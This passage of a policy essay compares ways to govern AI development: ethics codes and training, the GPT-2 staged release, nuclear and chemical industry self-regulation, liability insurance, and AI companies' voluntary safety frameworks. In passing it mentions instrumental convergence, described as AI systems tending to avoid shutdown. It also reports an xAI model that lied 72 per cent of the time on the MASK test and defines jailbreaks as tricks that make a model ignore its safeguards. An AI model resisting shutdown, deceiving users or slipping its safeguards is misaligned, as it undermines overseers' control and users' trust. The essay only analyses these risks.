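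Seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference to the answers of students or professionals in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics, so it does not show that both are useless. The groups were also so small that if the code had cut the share of professionals willing to cheat from 40 to 25 per cent, the study would probably have missed the effect. Participants reported only what they would do, and people may behave worse under pressure from a real manager. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other occupations in which people with a code made fewer unethical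 choices, and two in which the code had no significant effect.

More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers had not assigned anyone to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But if knowing about the scandal did make students less willing, a course on past disasters might change behavior more than a list of principles.

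### Courses in research ethics

Since the early 1990s, American funders have required many researchers to take courses in research ethics. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 studies of such courses and expressed the effects in standard deviations, so results from different tests can be compared. An effect of 0.64 means that the average person who took the course scored higher than about 74 per cent of people who had not.

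| What the studies measured | Average effect | Number of results | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.64 | 28 | 1,086 |
| Attitudes | 0.46 | 6 | 184 |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 | 13 | 407 |
| Moral judgement | 0.41 | 23 | 803 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 5 | 121 |

The effect on behaviour is the largest and the least reliable. It comes from only 121 people, and "behaviour" included what participants planned to do and how confident they felt about doing it. One measure was whether they filled in a questionnaire carelessly. Filling in a questionnaire carefully is very different from giving up a discovery or a job because the work is dangerous.

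Courses that made learners imagine how they would handle a problem themselves improved moral judgement by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for those that discussed cases impersonally. Teaching people about ethical codes improved only their knowledge, which fits the ACM experiment.

Cochrane's *Preventing misconduct and promoting integrity in research and publication*, a 2016 review of 31 studies with 9,571 participants, found that training had some effect on attitudes but only a small or brief effect on knowledge. Its finding on knowledge was much less positive probably partly because of which studies it included. Cochrane excluded studies without a control group, and Katsarov and colleagues found that such studies may exaggerate gains in knowledge.

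Cochrane rated the evidence very low quality and found no study of whether training stops scientists from inventing or altering data. The clearest change in conduct was that students generally plagiarised less after practical exercises or after using software that detects copied text. Students who use the software learn what counts as copying, but they also see how easily a teacher could catch them, so part of the improvement may come from deterrence.

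In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two researchers who worked on the review suggested that most researchers may already know what misconduct is, and so don't commit it out of ignorance. Other reviews have not found much larger effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* found a modest overall benefit across 26 evaluations. *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* found that 25 business programmes had a minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

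More recent studies have not settled whether ethics training changes what researchers do. In a 2025 survey of 244 researchers in Ethiopia, *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, those who had taken ethics training were not significantly less likely to report misconduct, while those under pressure to publish were more likely to. A survey cannot show what the same people would have done without the training. A 2026 study in Nepal, *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge*, tested members of research ethics committees, who judge other researchers' proposals, before and after a course. The share who could identify two basic ethical principles rose from 27 to 52 per cent, but after the course 68 per cent still gave a wrong answer about recognising misconduct, such as the improper use of a student's dissertation.

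### When a fine becomes a price

The case for putting education before rules would be stronger if rules could weaken people's existing motives to behave well. The best-known evidence is a field experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents arrived late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

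Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had previously felt they were imposing on the teachers, and that the fine turned the teachers' time into something they could buy. They also considered the possibility that parents had not known how the centre would respond to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small bill.

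The fine was very low compared with the 75 shekels charged for illegal parking in Israel at the time, and "A Fine Is a Price" does not deny that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual. The experiment is therefore a warning about token penalties. An AI company that pays a small fine for skipping a safety test may come to treat the fine as the price of skipping it, and its engineers may stop feeling that they have done anything wrong. A rule that closed the company's data centre would be hard to mistake for a price. Companies may also feel less guilt to begin with than parents who had to face a tired teacher, so a fine may have less guilt to remove.

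Among scientists, rules do not seem to have weakened integrity in general. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared retracted or corrected papers with similar papers that were neither. Misconduct appeared more likely in countries without national policies on research integrity, in countries that paid cash bonuses for publications, and in settings where colleagues found it hard to criticise each other. Countries differ in many ways, so the policies may not have caused the difference. But the pattern fits Baum's argument, since rules and a critical culture went together with better conduct. Fanelli and colleagues also did not find pressure to publish to be a major cause of misconduct, which conflicts with the Ethiopian survey.

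### Norms about publishing AI research

AI researchers traditionally publish their methods, and often their code and models. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) notes that where a ban on a harmful use is unworkable, limiting access to the technology may reduce misuse, but it also interferes with the sharing that helps useful research. A group from 14 organisations asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) how the field could develop strong, enforceable norms without letting them become rigid or biased.

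In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI hoped that this staged approach would become a norm, and some other laboratories adopted it.

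By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it knew of no public release of a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in early June that he would publish his own version on 1 July, but changed his mind after researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere talked to him. Two days after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put a full-size replica online. Training it had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that open models would help people detect machine-written text.

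Most of the groups that could have published a full-size GPT-2 held back, but the public had one after six months anyway. The norm was also less durable than Baum hoped. In 2020 Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, which built and published open models similar to GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, partly so that independent researchers could study them. But GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, and OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers might show more restraint with a model they believed could kill people.

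NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors submitting to its 2020 meeting to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of the statements and found that they varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. By then NeurIPS had replaced the statement with a checklist.

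The statements could hardly have changed the research they described, because researchers wrote them after finishing it. Stanford University stepped in earlier, requiring researchers who sought money from one of its AI grant programmes to first describe their project's risks to society and agree with a faculty panel on how to reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, reported that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent, and the researchers were judging themselves. Still, this is better evidence of changed conduct than exists for most ethics courses. Because the panel could hold up the money, the scheme combined education with licensing.

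### What AI researchers believe

Education can do more when people are unaware of a danger, but surveys suggest that many AI researchers are already worried. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). A strong majority wanted safety research to have higher priority and thought that laboratories should review work for possible harms before publishing it. That same year, a few individuals decided whether to publish GPT-2.

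A larger survey in 2023, by Grace and colleagues, received answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics object that AI researchers are not experts on the future of society. That is a good reason to distrust their forecasts, but the answers are still evidence of what they believe. A large share think their field might cause a catastrophe and continue to work in it. Some may be working on safety, and others may think their own project adds nothing to the danger.

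A smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, is more encouraging for educators. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them. Either way, AI differs from ordinary misconduct, where nearly everybody already accepts that inventing data is wrong.

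People who agree about the danger still face pressure to compete. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) found a consensus among leading experts on a set of safety measures for AI companies. Participants at a workshop that May discussed obstacles to these measures, including incentives to race and the possibility that a company would sacrifice profit for safety only if its rivals did too. They also feared that a company's records of the risks it had found could be used against it in a lawsuit. Some wanted outside pressure on the companies to improve.

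### The few who remain unpersuaded

The main objection to relying on education, as the GPT-2 episode illustrates, is that a few unpersuaded people may be enough to cause the harm. Suppose twenty teams could build a dangerous system, and training gives each an independent 95 per cent chance of deciding against it. The chance that all twenty decide against it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Even the 95 per cent is optimistic, because no ethics course has come close to persuading that share of its students to give up something they wanted.

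People who take the dangers of AI seriously do not always hold back from developing it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and set up a company that now competes with it to build the most capable models. They argued that if powerful AI was coming anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders. Physicists at Los Alamos had reasoned similarly that the Allies should build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. An ethics course that convinced every student of the danger could therefore either increase or reduce the number who go on to develop AI.

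Defenders of education can reply that a frontier model takes hundreds of skilled staff, far more than a copy of GPT-2 did. If many refuse to take part, the work becomes slower and more expensive. Refusal has worked against a single employer. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

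Education also supplies people who can write and enforce rules. Baum pointed out that governments need staff who understand AI, if only to avoid restricting harmless systems and missing harmful ones. Private companies pay much more, so governments may have to rely on people who think working for them is the right thing to do. He added that researchers will resist regulation less if concern for society is normal in their field. The biologists who met at Asilomar accepted limits on their own work and helped turn those limits into conditions for federal grants. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* similarly urges scientists today to develop ethical norms for AI research, draw attention to developers who follow them, and document harmful uses.

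A persuaded minority could matter most through reporting, because one informer can expose a whole project. Suppose 200 employees know that their company is secretly breaking a safety law, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent. If training raises each employee's chance to 1 per cent, the chance of exposure rises to 87 per cent, although 99 per cent of the staff would still keep quiet. Training would then greatly increase the probability of being caught, which is a deterrent in Becker's model, without the government hiring more inspectors.

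Real colleagues, however, do not decide independently. They watch one another, and if nobody speaks, each may conclude that there is no cause for concern. About sixty people outside He Jiankui's team knew or suspected what he was doing, and none of them raised a public alarm. At Volkswagen, as McNamara and colleagues note, software engineers objected to their managers about the cheating devices but did not go to the authorities. They recognized the ethical problem, and the emissions limits gave them a clear breach to report. An AI researcher who thinks her company is training something dangerous may have no breach to report. She has one only if a law covers the training, and she is more likely to report it if the law also protects her job.

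## Industries that police themselves: nuclear power and chemicals

Rival companies sometimes write their own safety rules after a disaster frightens them all. American nuclear operators did so in 1979, and American chemical companies did in 1989. The nuclear scheme had inspectors and grades, and a government agency that could close a plant backed it. The chemical scheme began with none of these, and its members seem to have cut their pollution more slowly than companies that never joined.

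Both industries acted because one company's accident can harm the others. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a failure often hurts the whole industry. Careful companies therefore have a reason to restrain careless ones, but every company is also tempted to benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving others to improve it. Nash adds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts.

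### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to police its own standards too. That December the nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also had a financial motive, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant does more damage than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the government's nuclear regulator, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it is why the operators acted so quickly.

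The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the institute after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies. It described a system that worked like this:

1. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site. A third of them were permanent inspectors, and the others were on loan from the operators.
2. The site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year the institute's president revealed all the grades to the operators' 26 chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot.
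3. The industry's own insurance company looked at the grades and charged highly rated plants less. An operator that left the institute would probably have lost its cover.
4. If the institute found serious problems, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which could order the plant to close.

In December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations began reporting pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. Despite more inspections and stern letters, the plant did not improve enough to satisfy them, and in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down. A panel of industry experts condemned the company's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The episode established the institute's reputation, but peer pressure alone had failed for more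 than two years before the NRC acted.

In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, the institute describes its current methods. It now monitors data from every plant continuously and gives weak plants more attention. It can suspend a member that ignores it, and it makes sure the NRC is told about any breach of federal rules. Otherwise it keeps its findings confidential and expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. Confidentiality encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it also weakens market discipline because neighbours, courts and most investors never see the institute's grades. In AI, by contrast, outside groups publish ratings of companies' promises.

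### Did the institute make reactors safer?

In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that by 2010 the figure was around 91 per cent. The average reactor's automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

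It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and from the 1990s competition in electricity markets rewarded plants that ran without interruption. Jeff Place, a senior executive at the institute, told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* that the operators' own teams deserve most of the credit.

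The absence of meltdowns is also weaker evidence than it sounds. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the true risk were one meltdown in every 3,000 reactor-years, there would still have been a 22 per cent chance of seeing none. Few people would call that risk safe, because with about 94 reactors in operation it would mean a meltdown about every 32 years.

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant delay shutting down for a crack inspection. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an official task force concluded that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience. Spreading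 such experience was one of the institute's main jobs, and in 2003 it began special reviews of this kind of corrosion.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, has complained that the institute inspects some plants too gently and is funded by the companies it judges. The government regulator, the NRC, still relies on it. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the institute's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer government inspections. This reasoning is risky if fear of the regulator helps keep that culture strong.

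Newcomers may also choose not to join. Several start-ups, some from Silicon Valley, plan to build new types of small reactor. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined the institute's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine said it was too early to commit. Membership is voluntary, but a start-up may in practice have to join to get insurance.

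AI developers would find the nuclear model hard to copy. Like nuclear operators, they are few and have large sites. But for decades government regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so they lost little by teaching one another. The National Commission heard a warning that oil companies might resist inspections like the nuclear industry's for fear of revealing secrets to competitors. An AI company would have even more to fear if a rival's engineers spent two weeks studying how it trains its models.

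### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's self-regulation scheme, Responsible Care, followed a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. Canadian companies launched the scheme in 1985, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. The industry needed to improve its reputation, as the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

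Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't specify how much companies had to achieve. One required them to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, which could expel persistent offenders but never did. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

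Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, soon identified the temptation to free-ride as a weakness of Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, then measured the programme's results by following 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. American law requires such plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then calculated whether each plant polluted more or less than expected for its size and line of business.

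Members were already dirtier than comparable companies when they joined, and they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen" because outsiders could not tell a serious member from one that had joined for the reputation, so a dirty company could put in less effort.

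The evidence that the programme did harm is inconclusive. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. That comparison relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it might have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The study is stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it down.

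Later research found a similar result for pollution but a better one for accidents. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. A companion paper by the same two economists found that members had substantially fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on other people. If so, self-regulation works best where companies already have their own reasons to be careful.

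The association gradually added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Later in the decade, members were required to have their management systems certified by independent auditors. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, called the move to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox contributed directly to improving the programme.

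Certification made it harder for companies to join in name only, but data ending in 1996 cannot show whether it made members pollute less. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company sets and tracks targets, but those targets may be modest. The same doubt applies to the board committees and audits that AI companies promised in September 2026.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

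In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep such promises. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a government policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were also less likely to follow through, although they had the most to improve. The study was not an experiment, and the plants that volunteered may have differed from the others in ways the data do not record. But it suggests that frequent inspection supports voluntary effort,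 and that a company that signs up only to escape a penalty may do the minimum.

Regulators can try to combine goodwill and threats by using them in the right order. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid, which a regulator climbs one step at a time:

1. It tries to persuade the company to comply.
2. If that fails, it sends a formal warning.
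3. It imposes a civil fine.
4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It suspends the company's licence.
6. It revokes the licence, which puts the company out of business.

Most cases should end at the first step, persuasion, which is why the pyramid is widest at the bottom. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down. Persuasion takes few resources and preserves goodwill, and it works better when both sides know the harshest penalty available. Peach Bottom went from advice and warnings to closure. In its early years, Responsible Care had little beyond persuasion.

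The enforcement pyramid depends on time and repeated contact. A regulator that begins with persuasion must find that persuasion has failed before it escalates, which took more than two years at Peach Bottom. An AI company could train several generations of models in that time. Where one breach could cause a catastrophe, a regulator would do better to start near the top of the pyramid and require a licence before the work begins.

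### Why lawsuits deter too little

Market discipline can restrain even a company that has promised nothing, when its product harms the people who buy it. A business will drop an AI system that loses files or gives clients false answers, but it has much less reason to drop one that serves it well and also helps a stranger build a weapon.

Victims can sue, but a developer that could not pay for the damage will tend to spend too little on safety. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure costing $400 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth the money. But the developer cannot lose more than its $100 billion, so the measure reduces its own expected loss by only $50 million a year,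 and leaving it out saves the developer an expected $350 million a year.

Compulsory insurance could correct this if premiums reflected the risk. With $300 billion of cover, the safety measure would cut a fair premium by $150 million. Together with the $50 million of its own that the developer would still save, that would recover half the cost of the measure. The cover would have to reach $700 billion before the measure paid for itself, which is roughly the combined capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers.

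Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents they would otherwise have paid for themselves. This effect, called moral hazard, is worst when the insurer charges the same premium whatever the company does.

### Could insurers regulate frontier AI?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Insurers sometimes inspect their customers, enforce safety codes, pay for research and refuse to cover the reckless. Sceptics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point out that insurers have also underpriced premiums to win business and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

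In Trout's framework, insurance can reduce harm only if something is already making companies too careless. Trout identifies several such pressures on frontier AI developers. They may be judgment-proof (unable to pay for all the harm they cause), they are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Safety research costs a company money immediately, while its rivals share the benefit. An "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt the whole industry, but the company that risked one would bear only part of the harm.

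Whether insurers would counteract these pressures depends on the kind of risk, customer and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. Trout concludes that the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer covering the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, as the nuclear operators do. A monopoly would not have to lower its standards to attract customers. The law would also stop a developer from using an insurer it alone owned, since the developer would still bear its own losses.

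Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless a law requires developers to buy the coverage. So even this proposal, which leaves most of the supervision to the market, starts with a government mandate. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which is a reason for some caution, although according to the article the company did not fund the research.

The article considers three objections. The first is that nobody can price the risk of frontier AI, because there is no history of claims. Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s and still sold cover, but only up to a limit, and Congress capped the operators' liability. The second is that insurers might use their political influence badly. The third is that lawmakers might treat insurance as a substitute for rules that apply before any harm occurs. The nuclear industry is a reassuring example here, since it has had insurance,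 peer inspection and a public regulator together for more than forty years.

Some catastrophes would destroy the insurer too. An insurer with $50 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to charge for the additional damage. Insurance is therefore better suited to an accident that costs tens of billions of dollars than to one that threatens civilisation.

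### What insurers and investors did in 2025 and 2026

Most large insurers responded to AI by trying to limit their exposure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that excluded claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Since January 2026, any American insurer has been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies.

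The developers themselves had little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, then worth about $500 billion, had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, which would leave no outside insurer to inspect them. A few specialist firms offered something closer to private regulation. The start-up Armilla arranged cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from malfunctioning AI tools, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combined insurance with safety standards and audits. These policies mostly protect businesses from everyday failures of the AI they use.

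An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no reason to check how safely anyone builds it. Exclusions may still lead businesses to choose AI systems more carefully, because they must pay for the systems' mistakes themselves. That encourages developers to make reliable products, but a reliable product can still be dangerous to others.

Investors showed little sign of demanding caution. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, on terms that could halve the total if OpenAI did not become a more conventional business by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October, and its non-profit parent kept control only after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Anthropic, which had warned repeatedly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors may have doubted the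 warnings, or expected other people to bear most of the loss. At Alphabet and Meta, worried shareholders could not have forced a change, because the founders hold most of the votes.

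## AI companies' voluntary safety promises since 2023

AI companies began policing themselves before a disaster, unlike nuclear operators and chemical companies, which began after disasters. They did so at the urging of governments that had few AI laws. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls the companies' voluntary promises the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI. Some American states and the European Union have since made parts of these promises compulsory, but the companies still write most of the content.

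### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. They promised to:

1. look for dangers before releasing a model by having staff and outsiders try to make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
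3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise sound and images made by AI
6. publish what each model can and cannot do
7. study AI's risks to society
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and appointed nobody to check them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it required nothing of a company whose models were less powerful than GPT-4. In September 2023 the White House extended the promises to any model more powerful than a company's own best existing model.

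Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. This was the most demanding of the promises because it covered development as well as release. Two of the signatories, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu), still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

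### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in roughly the same way:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. One example is giving substantial help to somebody with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.
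2. It tests each new model to see whether the model has reached the threshold or is close to it.
3. If so, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons and stronger security around the weights.
4. Somebody at the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the biological weapons threshold in the company's safety framework, so it released the model with stricter filters and security. Such a framework resembles licensing, except that the company itself decides whether its model can be released.

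Enforcement is often the weakest part of these promises. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can overrule it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Anthropic has a "responsible scaling officer" to oversee its policy, but one of the company's founders holds the job.

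A company also has to interpret its own rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three disputes. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies and is generally critical of the companies.

- In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 72 per cent of the time. It said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.
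- In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 85 per cent on a reasoning test, on which its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31 per cent. Its framework required new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that it had done more tests, which it did not publish.
- That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought its framework required, which led to an allegation that it had broken California law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

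Each company had an argument, and some may have been right, but no independent body could rule on them before the models went on sale.

### Scoring the White House promises

The most systematic attempt to check the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had invited outsiders to red-team its models. They looked for the answers in material that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

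The average score was 52 per cent, according to the published version. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' trade association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The forum may have helped its members comply, but they were also the largest developers, with the most staff to do the work and write about it.

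Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17 per cent, eleven companies scored zero, and none got full marks. Some of the eleven had few valuable weights to steal because they mostly used other companies' models. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The promise to protect weights is among the most important for preventing a catastrophe, because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy.

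A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may have kept its promise without saying so. Only the promise to report on models required companies to publish anything, and detailing a company's security could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably have disclosed more safely.

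The scores also don't measure how well a company did what it promised. A year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Companies could also score highly on promises that didn't apply to them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of those made no models that produced either.

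The method also cannot show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour. King and Lenox had years of emissions data on chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but nobody has comparable records of how AI companies behaved before July 2023. All 16 companies published what their models could do, though they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers.

### The retreat from promises to pause

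The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, took a broader and more subjective approach in its July 2026 index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

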